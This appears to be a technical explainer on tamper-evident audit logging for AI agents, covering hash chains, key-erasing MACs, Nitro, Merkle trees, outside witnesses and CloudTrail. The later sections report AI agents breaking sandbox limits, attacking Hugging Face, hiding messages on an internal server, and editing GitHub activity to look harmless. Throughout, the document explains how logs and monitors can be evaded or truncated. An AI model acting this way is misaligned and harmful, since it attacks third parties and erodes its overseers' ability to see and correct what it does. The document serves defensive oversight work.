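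Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a chain in which each logged event stores the hash of the previous one. They edited a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, and the chain revealed the edit at nine of them. It missed the edit to the last event because no later event stored its hash. The tests must not have recomputed the later hashes, since a recomputed chain would have passed the check at all ten positions.

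### Erasing each key after use

To stop an intruder from rebuilding the chain, the logger can use a secret key. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that only someone with the key can calculate. If the key stays the same, though, an intruder who takes over the machine can steal it and re-tag the whole log. The logger therefore changes the key after every record:

1. It calculates the tag tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, i || mᵢ).
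2. It calculates the next key, kᵢ₊₁ = F(kᵢ), where F is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse.
3. It erases kᵢ.

The auditor keeps a copy of k₁ in a safe place and can calculate every later key from it.

Suppose an intruder takes over the build machine just after record 2 and steals k₃. The intruder can calculate all later keys, and so forge the record of the connection and everything after it. But altering the record of the deletion would require k₂, which the logger has erased and which the intruder can't calculate from k₃. Bellare and Yee named this property forward integrity in 1997. According to Shepherd and colleagues, Bellare and Yee's scheme changed the key at regular intervals, whereas Schneier and Kelsey's scheme of 1998 derived a new key for each entry and chained the entries together. An intruder who steals a key can forge every record made since the last change of key,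 so a longer interval exposes more past records.

The scheme doesn't always reveal that records are missing from the end of a log. Suppose the intruder arrives after record 4, steals k₅ and deletes records 3 and 4. The tags on records 1 and 2 are still valid. The intruder can't write a new record 3, because k₃ no longer exists, and a new record 5 would leave an obvious gap. But if the intruder adds nothing, the auditor can't tell the log from one kept by a machine that stopped after record 2.

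To detect the cut, the auditor needs to know what should have come next. The logger can write a closing record at every normal shutdown, and the intruder can't forge one at position 3. The logger can also write a record every minute to show that it is still running, so that the log is suspicious from the first minute without one. Alternatively, another machine can keep a count of the records.

Anyone who can check these tags can also forge them, because both tasks need the same keys. The tags are therefore weak evidence in a dispute between the operator and a customer. Digital signatures avoid this by using a private key to sign and a public one to check. Researchers have designed several signature schemes that also protect earlier entries even if a key is stolen. However, Shepherd and colleagues cite attacks by Hartung on two of them, LogFAS and FssAgg, that let an intruder recover secret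 keys and forge logs.

### Nitro

Forward integrity helps only if the logger tags a record before the intruder steals its key. A program outside the kernel may be too slow to do this. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which an intruder gained administrator rights before the records of the attack had left the kernel. Their recorder, Nitro, therefore captures and tags each event inside the kernel with eBPF. They assume that the intruder can't read secrets in kernel memory before gaining those rights.

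Zhao and colleagues define Nitro's security goal, forward authenticity, as a game. An attacker chooses records for the logger to tag, then receives what an intruder would find on the machine at that point, including the current key and all the saved tags. The attacker wins by producing a log that passes the auditor's check with an original record missing or changed. Adding false records at the end doesn't count, because anyone with the current key can do that.

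Instead of keeping a tag for each record, Nitro combines them into one running tag, T. It also keeps a secret state, S, from which it derives the keys. For each record M, it does the following:

1. It adds the record's MAC to the running tag: T becomes T ⊕ G(K, M).
2. It derives a new state F(S, 0), a new key F(S, 1) and a mask X = F(S, 2).
3. It overwrites the old state and key.
4. From time to time, it saves the masked tag T ⊕ X with the log.

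Here G is the MAC function, and F produces values that look random to anyone without S. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so applying it twice with the same value cancels that value out.

The running tag T reveals when records have been deleted from the end of the log. After four records, T is t₁ ⊕ t₂ ⊕ t₃ ⊕ t₄. An intruder who deletes records 3 and 4 has to present t₁ ⊕ t₂. They could get it by cancelling t₃ and t₄ from T, but calculating those tags requires keys that Nitro has overwritten. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored its tags unmasked, so an intruder could cut the log short and present the saved tag for the shorter log.

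Zhao and colleagues prove that an attacker can win only by breaking F or G, or by guessing a tag. Nitro's tags have 64 bits, so a single guess has about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of being correct.

The saved tags also help the auditor find which records are intact. Suppose Nitro saves a tag every 100 records and someone edits record 640. The auditor's calculation matches the tag saved at record 600 but not the one at 700, so the first 600 records are intact. QuickLog2, an earlier system with a single tag for the whole batch, shows only that something in the batch has changed. A matching tag shows that records are intact only if they were made before the takeover, since an intruder with the current key can produce valid tags afterwards.

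eBPF programs can't use the processor's built-in encryption instructions. Nitro therefore uses Chaskey, a MAC function designed for small processors, and gives each processor core its own key, state and running tag so that the cores don't have to wait for one another. On a 36-core machine, the keys and states take up about 1.2 KB, compared with 3.2 MB of prepared keys in KennyLoggings. A smaller secret is harder to steal through a side channel.

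Nitro's developers measured the share of log data that each system lost under heavy load. The second row is for eAudit with Nitro's tagging method added and the rest of its design unchanged.

| System | Mail server | Starting processes | Reading and writing | Compiling the Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 93.9% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 30.9% |
| eAudit with tagging | 35.7% | 29.6% | 52.1% | 9.8% |
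| eAudit without tagging | 1.9% | 0.2% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Nitro | 0.4% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 0% |

QuickLog2 therefore accounts for the losses of 31% to 98% mentioned earlier. eAudit lost little, though slightly more than in its developers' own tests.

With QuickLog2, the test programs also used between 16% and 895% more processor time than they did on their own. In tests with ordinary programs, such as a web browser and a web server, Nitro's overhead was less than a quarter of QuickLog2's on average. Under heavy load, Nitro's overhead was less than a tenth of NoDrop's. But NoDrop makes programs wait when it would otherwise lose records, so part of its extra overhead comes from keeping a more complete log.

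If a full buffer discards even one record after Nitro has added it to the running tag, the auditor's calculation will no longer match the tag. The auditor can't tell from the tag alone whether the machine was overloaded or someone deleted evidence. An operator should keep a separate count of discarded records, preferably on another machine.

Nitro can also leave records in memory for longer than eAudit, because a tagged record is as tamper-evident there as on disk. Nitro empties each core's buffer every 0.2 seconds and the shared buffer every second. At 20,000 events a second, an intruder could erase up to about 24,000 records before they reached storage, compared with 300 in HardLog's exposure window. The auditor would know they were missing but couldn't recover them. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining tagging with non-rewritable storage, so that most of the earlier records also survive.

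In two simulated attacks, each run 20 times, Nitro revealed every change and correctly identified the intact records. It saved a tag after every record in these tests. In normal use it saves tags less often, so it would locate a change less precisely.

A variant called Nitro-R saves space by dropping duplicates before it tags them. If a process makes the same call with the same arguments twice within a second, Nitro-R keeps one record. Suppose the script in the build repair deletes `results.xml`, recreates it and deletes it again. If one process makes both deletion calls within a second, the log could omit the second and still pass every check. Zhao and colleagues recommend the original Nitro where log integrity matters more than speed.

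### SealFS and Custos

*Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (Abela, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) describes SealFS, which protects earlier records by using up a stored key instead of calculating new keys. Before logging starts, the operator generates a long random key and keeps a copy on another machine. For each record, SealFS reads the next piece of the key, overwrites that piece on the disk and uses it to calculate a tag. The tag covers the record, its position in the log and the piece's position in the key. The auditor uses the copy to check the tags.

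An intruder can't restore the overwritten pieces, so the used part of the key can also show how many records there once were. The disadvantage is the length of the key. At 32 bytes per record and 20,000 records a second, SealFS would use about 55 GB of key a day. A later version, SealFSv2, reduces this by deriving the keys for several tags from each piece. The operator also has to make sure that overwriting destroys the old piece, since solid-state drives often write new data elsewhere and leave the old data in place for a while. Abela and colleagues propose keeping the key in a separate security device, which would also calculate the tags.

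Custos, the 2020 system mentioned earlier, keeps its signing key in an enclave, a trusted execution environment inside a single program. An intruder who controls the kernel can't read the key directly, so the logger doesn't need to replace the key after each record. The enclave keeps a running hash of the log and signs the hash when an auditor asks. Other machines on the network can act as auditors, so they may discover tampering soon after it happens.

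The operator has to trust the processor, including its resistance to the attacks on enclaves described earlier. Records also travel from the kernel to the program that contains the enclave, and an intruder who takes over the kernel during that time can change them before they enter the running hash. Nitro avoids this delay by tagging records in the kernel, but an intruder with administrator rights can obtain its current key.

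### Merkle trees and history trees

To check one record in a hash chain of a million, an auditor may have to recalculate most of the chain. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The logger hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. For the four records of the build repair, the tree looks like this:

```
                root = H(e || f)
               /                \
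       e = H(a || b)        f = H(c || d)
        /       \            /       \
   a = H(m₁)  b = H(m₂)  c = H(m₃)  d = H(m₄)
```

Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to know whether the log contains the record of the deletion, m₂. The logger supplies m₂ and the hashes a and f. The auditor calculates b from m₂, then e from a and b, then the root from e and f. If the result matches the root the auditor already has, m₂ is in the log. This is a membership proof, also called an inclusion proof. The auditor doesn't need to read the other records, so a company can show a customer the deletion without disclosing the rest of the build.

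Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of n records needs about log₂ n hashes. For a million records, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries. Producing that proof took about 19 milliseconds, mostly because the prototype loaded every hash in the tree instead of just the ones it needed.

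The auditor also needs to know that the log has only grown since the last visit. A consistency proof shows that the earlier version is the beginning of the current one. When the log had two records, its root was e. For the four-record log, the logger supplies f, and the auditor checks that H(e || f) equals the new root. If someone had changed record 1 in the meantime, the new root would no longer be computed from e, and no one could feasibly find an f that made the check pass. Larger logs may need several hashes, but the number still grows with log₂ n.

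Crosby and Wallach developed this method for logs in 2009 and called the structure a history tree. Zhang reports that the history tree needed only 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses similar trees.

A Merkle tree uses no secret, so anyone who holds all the records can change one and build a new tree. The proofs are therefore only as reliable as the auditor's copy of the root.

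### Outside witnesses

An operator could also keep two versions of the log. In a dispute over the build repair, the operator might show one reader a log in which `rm` deletes the results and another reader a log in which it doesn't. Both logs can have valid hashes, so neither reader would notice anything wrong.

An outside witness can expose this by keeping the log's length and root:

1. The logger regularly sends the witness the number of records and the root, with a digital signature.
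2. The witness checks a consistency proof against the last root it accepted.
3. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new number and root.
4. Each reader compares their own log with what the witness stored.

If both readers have four records but different roots, at most one can match the witness's copy. Two different signed roots for the same number of records also prove that the logger signed two versions. The witness doesn't need to see the records, but it can't tell which version is true, and it helps only if both readers consult it.

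The witness's count also reveals records missing from the end of the log. If the witness stored a count of four and the auditor receives two records with valid tags, two are missing. Records made after the last report can still be deleted without the count revealing it, so shorter intervals between reports leave fewer records at risk.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain as the witness. Their logger groups events into batches and builds a Merkle tree for each one. It then combines the batch's root Mₜ with the previous result:

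Rₜ = H(Mₜ || Rₜ₋₁)

The blockchain stores only the 32-byte value Rₜ and a link to its predecessor. If someone removes a whole batch, the next batch's link no longer matches the batch before it. Bindschaedler and colleagues forked the log into two versions at ten different positions. Comparison with the blockchain exposed all ten forks, while the hash chain and Merkle trees alone exposed none.

At the assumed fees, posting the roots for 100,000 events in batches of 100 costs $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. The cost depends on the number of posts, not the number of events. On the cheaper network, one post a minute would cost about $3.30 a day, even for a kernel recorder that captured 20,000 events a second. However, an intruder could rewrite up to a minute of records between posts without contradicting a published root.

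Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. If two companies already trust the same auditor or timestamping service, using it may be cheaper and simpler than using a blockchain. A public blockchain is more useful when they haven't agreed on a neutral party in advance. Someone still has to store the records, because a lost log can't be restored from its root, and someone has to notice if the operator stops posting roots.

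### Recorders made for agents

Several recent recorders apply these methods to agents' tool calls. Operators comparing them should check who captures each event, who holds the key and who witnesses the count.

| Design | Who captures the event | Who holds the key | Who witnesses the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to History | The agent reports its own action | The recorder, on the user's machine | Nobody yet |
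| Agent Flight Recorder | Software between the agent and its tools | The operator, to post the roots | A public blockchain |
| halo-record | A package inside the agent's program | Nobody, since the chain has no key | An outside party, if the operator arranges one |

Zhang argues that people have a right to a verifiable record of what agents do on their own computers, and presents a recorder called PunkGo. Zhang calls it a kernel, but it is an ordinary program that runs outside the operating system's kernel. An agent carries out an action itself and then reports the result to PunkGo. PunkGo checks that the report has the right format and that the agent had permission, then adds the report to a Merkle tree. In the build repair, an agent could report that the tests had passed and supply a hash of invented output, and PunkGo would record the claim without checking whether it was true.

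Zhang states that PunkGo's log is complete only for actions that reach the recorder, fall within the agent's permissions and fit its budget. In a test with 20 actions, PunkGo logged the 15 permitted ones and left out the five it refused, which an auditor looking for attempts to exceed permissions would also want. Zhang also excludes attacks by an intruder with administrator rights, who could stop PunkGo and rebuild the tree. PunkGo can export signed roots for an outside witness, but no such witness exists yet. PunkGo handles about 400 actions a second, which is enough for one person's agents but far too few for system calls.

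Agent Flight Recorder stores more context for each tool call. Its eight fields include the action the model proposed, any approval, the command that ran, and its effects. Another field records the agent that delegated the task, which would help an auditor assign responsibility among several agents. In tests on artificial workloads, the recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for a plain log. Most tool calls take much longer than that. Preparing a blockchain post takes up to about 30 milliseconds, but a finished product could do this in the background.

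The recorder can encrypt each event's contents with a separate key. If a customer disputes three tool calls, the operator can disclose the keys for those three, and the customer can check the contents against the published root without reading the rest.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a smaller tool, a Python package by Brian Kuan that runs inside the agent. It writes one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval, and each line includes the hash of the previous line. The chain uses no key, so anyone can check it, but whoever holds the file can also remove a day's records and rebuild the chain. Detecting this requires a witness, an outside party that stores the number of records and the latest hash. A vendor can run a witness for its own purposes, but this proves nothing to a customer who distrusts the vendor. Kuan plans to fund the project by offering a hosted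 witness service.

Halo-record keeps a hash and a redacted summary of each tool call's arguments rather than the full text. This protects customers' data, but an auditor may need to get the original command from another source to understand what happened.

The halo-record package is also part of the program it records, so an agent that can change its own program can alter an event before the package hashes it, or skip the recorder. Agent Flight Recorder similarly misses actions that bypass the software between the agent and its tools. An operator who needs evidence of what ran should add a recorder such as Nitro. All of these logs can share one outside witness.

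### False entries and events that nobody entered

A tag or a witness protects a false entry as well as a true one, so neither would have exposed the falsified tool calls at OpenAI. If the witness stored a count of four, four records entered the log, but five events may have happened. All the hashes and counts still match when an action never reaches the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness isn't one of their goals.

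An operator can reduce this gap by recording events closer to where they happen. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the software that passes tool calls to the tools in a trusted execution environment, with remote attestation to show that nobody has replaced it. This would make tool calls harder to tamper with on their way to the tools, but a script started by a tool can still act without making another tool call. Zhang suggests comparing an agent's reports with system calls recorded through eBPF. This could expose a claimed test run that never started a test program, but someone must first match the system calls to the reports.

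Numbering events inside the kernel, before they enter a buffer, would also reveal records that the log pipeline later lost, because they would leave gaps in the sequence. But if `curl` opens its connection in a way that none of the recorder's hooks cover, the event never gets a number and leaves no gap.

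## Sending records to a separate system

In the build repair, `curl` might open its connection without triggering any of the recorder's hooks. Its packets still have to cross the company's network, where a firewall can record them whatever happens on the agent's machine. An operator can also send the machine's own records to another computer soon after the sensor makes them. An intruder who later takes over the agent's machine would then have to break into that computer too to change the records stored there.

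### From the sensor to the reader

A record of the deletion would normally travel like this:

1. The forwarder, a program on the agent's machine, takes the record from the sensor and puts it in a queue on disk.
2. It sends the record over an encrypted channel, on which each machine proves its identity with a certificate.
3. The collector, a program on a separate machine, adds the sender's identity and the time of arrival.
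4. The collector writes the record to a write-once store, which accepts new records but refuses to change or delete them for a set period.
5. The collector sends an acknowledgement, and the forwarder removes the record from its queue.
6. An auditor searches the store with an account that can read records but not write them.

If the collector acknowledged a record and then crashed before storing it, neither machine would have a copy. With the order above, a crash only makes the forwarder send the record again, and the collector can discard the duplicate. The older syslog protocol often sends each record as a single packet, with no acknowledgement and no proof of who sent it, so records can be lost unnoticed and other machines can forge them.

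The collector should identify the sender by its certificate, not by the text of the record. An intruder with administrator rights can usually use the machine's private key to submit false records in its name. But they can't submit records as another machine or remove those already in the store.

Forwarders usually send records in batches. If a forwarder sends one batch a second and the acknowledgement takes 50 milliseconds, a record can be at risk for just over a second, compared with 15 milliseconds for HardLog. In the earlier example, the agent took over the kernel 88 milliseconds after the deletion, so the record would probably not have left the machine yet. HardLog and OmniLog better protect records written just before a takeover, but a remote copy survives even if someone destroys or reinstalls the whole machine.

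If the network link fails, the queue grows and every record in it stays exposed. At 20,000 events a second, an hour's outage produces 72 million records, or about 1.2 GB in eAudit's format and 61 GB in Linux Audit's. An intruder might cut the link to keep those records within reach. The operator can have a separate controller pause the agent whenever the collector loses contact for more than a minute, but ordinary network faults that last that long will then interrupt the agent's work too.

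### A quiet agent or a silenced sensor

If the collector receives nothing for ten minutes, the agent may be waiting for its model, or someone may have stopped the sensor. Sequence numbers reveal a missing record only when a later one arrives. Suppose the sensor numbers the deletion record 502 and the connection record 503. If the collector has 501 and 503, the gap shows that a record is missing, but if it has only 501, nothing shows that there should be more.

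A sensor sends regular messages, called heartbeats, to show that it is still running. Each heartbeat should contain the sensor's latest sequence number, the number of records it has discarded and its clock reading. The collector can compare these with what it has stored.

| Heartbeats | Other evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| On time, latest number 501 | The collector has every record up to 501 | The sensor has recorded nothing since |
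| On time, latest number 503 | The collector has records only up to 501 | Records are late or lost on the way |
| On time, latest number 501 | The firewall has a new connection from the machine | The sensor missed the event, or someone altered the sensor |
| Missing | The firewall still has traffic from the machine | The sensor or forwarder has stopped |
| Missing | No traffic either | The machine is off or disconnected |

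The operator has to decide how many missing heartbeats should raise an alarm. If the sensor sends one a minute and the network loses 1% of them at random, two in a row would go missing about once a week, and three in a row about once in two years. Across 1,000 machines, though, three in a row would go missing more than once a day. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent than this. Waiting for the third missing heartbeat also gives an intruder up to three minutes before the alarm.

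A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running. If the forwarder creates the heartbeats, they will continue even if someone stops the sensor. A test event covers more of the pipeline. For example, a scheduled program can create and delete a marker file every few minutes. The record of those actions has to pass through the sensor, the forwarder and the collector, so a missing record reveals a failure in any of them. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its detection controls work.

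An intruder who controls the kernel can fake both heartbeats and test records, so the operator also needs outside evidence, such as the firewall's record in the third row.

### Records made outside the agent's machine

In the kernel's audit log, the `saddr` field for the `curl` connection decodes to the address 203.0.113.7 and port 443. A network gateway, through which traffic leaves the company's network, can record the same address and port at about the same time, which confirms the connection independently of the kernel. The gateway can also count the bytes sent. If it counted 60 KB, the script can't have sent a 40 GB database over that connection. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT firm, Hugging Face used network flow logs to rule out bulk data extraction after the July 2026 attack.

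A gateway that only forwards encrypted traffic can't record the traffic's contents. A company can make the gateway decrypt the traffic by installing the gateway's certificate on its machines, but the gateway then handles everyone's passwords unencrypted and becomes a valuable target for attackers.

A gateway also identifies only the last machine that forwarded the traffic. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages, so a log at the edge of the network would have listed that server as the source. OpenAI had also given many workloads the same Artifactory credential, so the account name in the server's own log could not have distinguished one agent from another. An operator who lets agents connect through such a server should give each run its own credential.

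Cloud providers keep a control-plane log of the commands that create machines, change network rules or read stored passwords. The provider's own computers carry out these commands, so it can record them without relying on the agent's machine. The log doesn't include file deletions inside a virtual machine or ordinary `curl` connections, because these aren't control-plane commands. If the script had first used the machine's cloud credentials to relax a network rule, the log would include that change.

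The model's provider receives the text of every request. Its log can show that the model issued a call to run the script, and that the harness's next request contained the output "all tests passed". If someone later edited the operator's transcript, it would differ from the provider's copy. But if the output was false when the harness recorded it, the provider's copy is false too. Providers often delete this text after a limited period, and some customers arrange for them not to store it. An operator who wants to rely on this evidence should agree on retention terms with the provider in advance, or log the requests at their own proxy.

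The service an agent connects to may have a decrypted record of what it received, which an operator can use if the service's owner is willing to share it. The content visible on the service may have changed since the agent acted. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an agent under test there that edited its earlier activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to make it look harmless. AISI and GitHub later removed what the agent had left behind. An operator should ask for copies before any such clean-up, as OpenAI did when it preserved its agents' files on an outside storage service before removing them.

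| Record | Request to run the script | Deletion | Outside connection | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network gateway | No | No | Yes | Volume, and contents if it decrypts them |
| Cloud control plane | No | No | Only related changes to network rules | No |
| Model provider | Yes | Only if the output mentioned it | Only if the output mentioned it | No |
| Contacted service | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the owner kept it |

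None of these records independently confirms the deletion, because deleting a local file sends nothing over the network. The auditor still depends on the kernel or the hypervisor to confirm it.

### How CloudTrail protects its log files

CloudTrail is the control-plane log of Amazon Web Services (AWS). It delivers log files to a bucket, a storage area in Amazon's S3 service. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes an optional feature that makes later changes to those files detectable:

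1. CloudTrail calculates a SHA-256 hash of each log file it delivers.
2. Every hour, it lists the new log files and their hashes in a digest file.
3. It adds the signature of the previous digest, so that the digests form a chain.
4. It signs the new digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

The administrator of a customer's account doesn't have the private key, so they can't rebuild the chain after changing a log file. The auditor has to trust AWS instead of the administrator.

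CloudTrail also delivers a digest for an hour with no activity. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that an empty digest lets a customer confirm that CloudTrail delivered no log files in that hour. The digest therefore works like a signed heartbeat, though an hour is a long interval for an agent.

After the feature is turned on, someone still has to run the `validate-logs` command to check the logs (AWS, 2026). The command starts with the newest digest in the chosen period, checks its signature and the hashes of the log files it lists, and works backwards. It checks only files that a digest lists, so it raises no error if someone puts a forged log file in the bucket. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular file is genuine has to look for it in the detailed output.

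The summary can also be misleading. In AWS's sample, 22 of 23 digests and 63 of 63 log files are valid. The log file count leaves out any files listed in the invalid digest, and nobody can establish what happened in the hour that digest covers. The summary also gives the period the auditor requested and the period for which the command found results. Comparing the two is useful because no later digest refers to the newest one, so its deletion could otherwise go unnoticed.

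An administrator can still create a gap. AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* states that the console turns validation on by default for new trails (sets of logging instructions), and that a single option turns it off. No digests cover periods when validation is off or logging is stopped. When someone stops logging, CloudTrail delivers a final digest that can cover events up to and including the command to stop. The auditor may therefore learn who created the gap, but not what happened during it. Gaps can also appear by accident. A mistake in the bucket's access policy can delay digests, which may then arrive out of order and make the chain look broken temporarily.

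Changing which events a trail selects is harder to notice. An administrator can exclude a whole class of events, and every later digest will still be valid, because the digests cover only the files that CloudTrail delivered. CloudTrail normally logs this change. AWS also keeps a separate 90-day history of control-plane commands, which customers can't edit or turn off.

### What Object Lock leaves to the administrator

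CloudTrail puts the digests in the same bucket as the log files, so someone with permission to delete one can often delete both. The digest chain can reveal the loss but can't restore the deleted files. S3 Object Lock, a write-once feature, prevents the deletion. It locks each version of a file separately. If someone uploads a new file under an old name, S3 keeps both versions, each locked until its own date.

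The customer chooses between two S3 lock modes. In governance mode, ordinary users cannot override the lock, but an administrator with a special permission can. In compliance mode, even the root user, the most powerful identity in the account, cannot override it.

| Administrator's action | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a locked version | Possible with the special permission | Refused |
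| Shorten the lock on an existing version | Possible with the special permission | Refused |
| Upload a different version under the same name | Possible | Possible |
| Shorten the default lock for future files | Possible | Possible |
| Stop CloudTrail or change what it selects | Possible | Possible |
| Delete an encryption key that the customer controls | Possible, after a waiting period | Possible, after a waiting period |
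| Close the account, after which AWS eventually deletes its contents | Possible | Possible |

An auditor who downloads the newest version may therefore get a replacement. The original is still in the bucket, but the auditor has to request it by its version identifier. Losing the encryption key is worse, because the locked file is still there but nobody can read it.

The best protection against most of these powers is to put the bucket and its key in a separate AWS account that nobody who runs the agents can administer. A company can also create one trail for all its accounts, which the administrators of individual accounts can't stop. Whoever controls the whole organisation can still stop it, so a company that has to convince outsiders needs a copy elsewhere.

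Compliance mode also prevents the company from deleting sensitive data logged by mistake. If an agent prints a password and the log includes it, the company can't remove that version until the lock expires. A careful operator might test the system with locks that last a few days before committing to year-long locks.

### When someone compromises the log pipeline

If every machine submits records with the same password, one compromised machine can forge records in any other's name. Each machine should have its own credential that lets it submit records but not read, list or delete them. For stronger protection, an operator can use a device that physically carries data in only one direction. Acknowledgements can't come back through it, so the forwarder has to send records more than once and the collector has to watch for gaps in the record numbers.

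The log store also shouldn't accept the administrator accounts that run the rest of the company. noze reports that one stolen credential at Hugging Face gave the intruder administrator access to several internal clusters because of a misconfigured shared account. If such an account could also delete logs, an intruder could erase the records with one stolen credential.

The collector has to process text that an intruder may have chosen, such as file names and commands. A flaw disclosed in 2021 in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, let an intruder run code on a machine by getting a program to log certain text. A less serious problem is that a line break in a file name can make the rest of the name look like a new record. The collector should store the bytes it receives before anything interprets them, and encode each field so that its contents can't be mistaken for part of the log's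 structure. A separate process that has no permission to delete anything can then interpret the records. A language model that reads the log needs the same isolation.

Filters can remove evidence without damaging the remaining records. If someone adds a rule at the collector that drops deletions in `/srv/build` as noise, the sensor still works, the heartbeats still arrive and every stored record passes its checks, but the record of `results.xml` being deleted is missing. The operator can require a second person to approve each change to the rules and store a history of the changes in another account. The operator can also count the records each rule drops and run a test event for every important type of action.

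The operator may itself want to delete a record. Two-person deletion requires one person to request the deletion and another to approve it, preferably after a delay in which others can object. This protects against a single dishonest or careless employee, but works less well if both people answer to the same manager. An outside witness can prove that records are missing, but restoring them requires an outside copy. The company can encrypt that copy and give the key to someone other than whoever stores it, so that neither can read the records alone.

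Clock errors can make otherwise accurate records misleading about the order of events. In the build repair, the kernel records the deletion at 412 milliseconds past the second. Suppose the gateway records the connection at 655, which is 243 milliseconds later. If each clock is off by at most 100 milliseconds, their combined error is at most 200, so the deletion came first. If each could be off by 150, the order is uncertain. The collector can estimate a machine's clock error by comparing the time in each heartbeat with the time it arrived. It should store that estimate beside the original timestamp rather than correct the timestamp, since the estimate may be wrong.

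### How OpenAI and Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack

OpenAI had a warning two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a search for network services on many machines. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

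The agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable on 4 July. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took the server offline and preserved its storage. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the message board meant. More records would not have helped much at that point, since responders already had evidence of the unusual behaviour and misjudged it.

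Hugging Face noticed the attack separately. It reported that a language model sorted its security alerts and that a combination of them exposed the intrusion. According to noze's summary of the company's later, more critical timeline, several tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had raised their priority or put them together in time. The attack had run over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

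That timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, appeared on 27 July, and Willison (2026) calls it extremely detailed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary, which explains which logs Hugging Face used. The agents had taken over a code sandbox at another company and launched the attack from there. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. It then matched them with its own logs from the machines that process datasets, its programming interface (API) and its pods, the groups of containers that run its services.

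From these, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. By noze's daily count, 7,677 of them (44%) took place on 11 July.

The total includes only what Hugging Face could recover. Many of the records came from a sandbox where the agents had administrator rights and could have changed them. Matching these records with the company's own logs could confirm individual actions, but couldn't show that the agents' logs were complete.

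The number is also a poor measure of the damage. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. An employee who worked on the timeline told Fortune that the agent had made every destructive cloud request with a setting that only simulates the result. An auditor who counted those requests without checking that setting would have mistaken simulated actions for real ones.

OpenAI did not connect its evaluation with the attack until 20 July, after a monitoring tool detected unusual requests by accounts associated with Artifactory. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had left with an outside storage service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigation had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The two companies established the connection by comparing their findings.

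OpenAI is now setting a common baseline for monitoring accounts, networks and control-plane activity across its research systems, and is adding the host sensors mentioned earlier. Responders should now also pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert from the monitors of model reasoning is false. This rule addresses the June decision more directly than any sensor does. OpenAI believes, in hindsight, that its present monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

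### Outbound traffic at the AI Security Institute

On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had allowed the agents to use the internet for a cybersecurity exercise, so this was not a sandbox escape. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

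The network record was enough to start the investigation, but Tor hides the final destination from the local network. To find out what the agents had done, AISI scanned the transcripts of all 122 runs automatically and had experts read them. In 10 of the runs, it identified 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, up to three days before the alert. AISI acknowledges that it found the traffic after the fact through general monitoring, and that a monitor designed for the evaluation might have caught it sooner. An agent that contacted the same people over ordinary web connections might not have triggered the alert. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls.

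### How long to keep records, and what to leave out

These incidents are a reason to keep logs for longer than a month. When OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, their first known file write to Artifactory was 91 days old. Their first known write to a Hugging Face repository, which OpenAI's internet gateway had logged, was 55 days old. A 30-day limit would have erased the records of both writes. At a gigabyte a day, six months of logs from one machine take up about 180 GB, which is cheap to store but slow to search without an index.

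Before deciding what to keep, an operator can try to reconstruct an ordinary run from its records. This will usually reveal missing fields sooner than reviewing the settings. *For the General Counsel*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, advises organisations to check whether their records would let them reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials, outside contacts and approvals, and anything it left behind.

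A detailed log also collects secrets. Command lines can contain passwords, and a transcript can include an entire private file. Hugging Face analysed the attack log with a model on its own machines, and reported that this had the side benefit of keeping the credentials in the log inside the company. Automatic redaction helps, but misses anything it doesn't recognise. According to noze, a simple scan of the Hugging Face logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, because the agents had compressed and encrypted the rest. Investigators found the others by reconstructing the encryption key. If Hugging Face had kept only redacted summaries, the investigators might have had nothing to decrypt.

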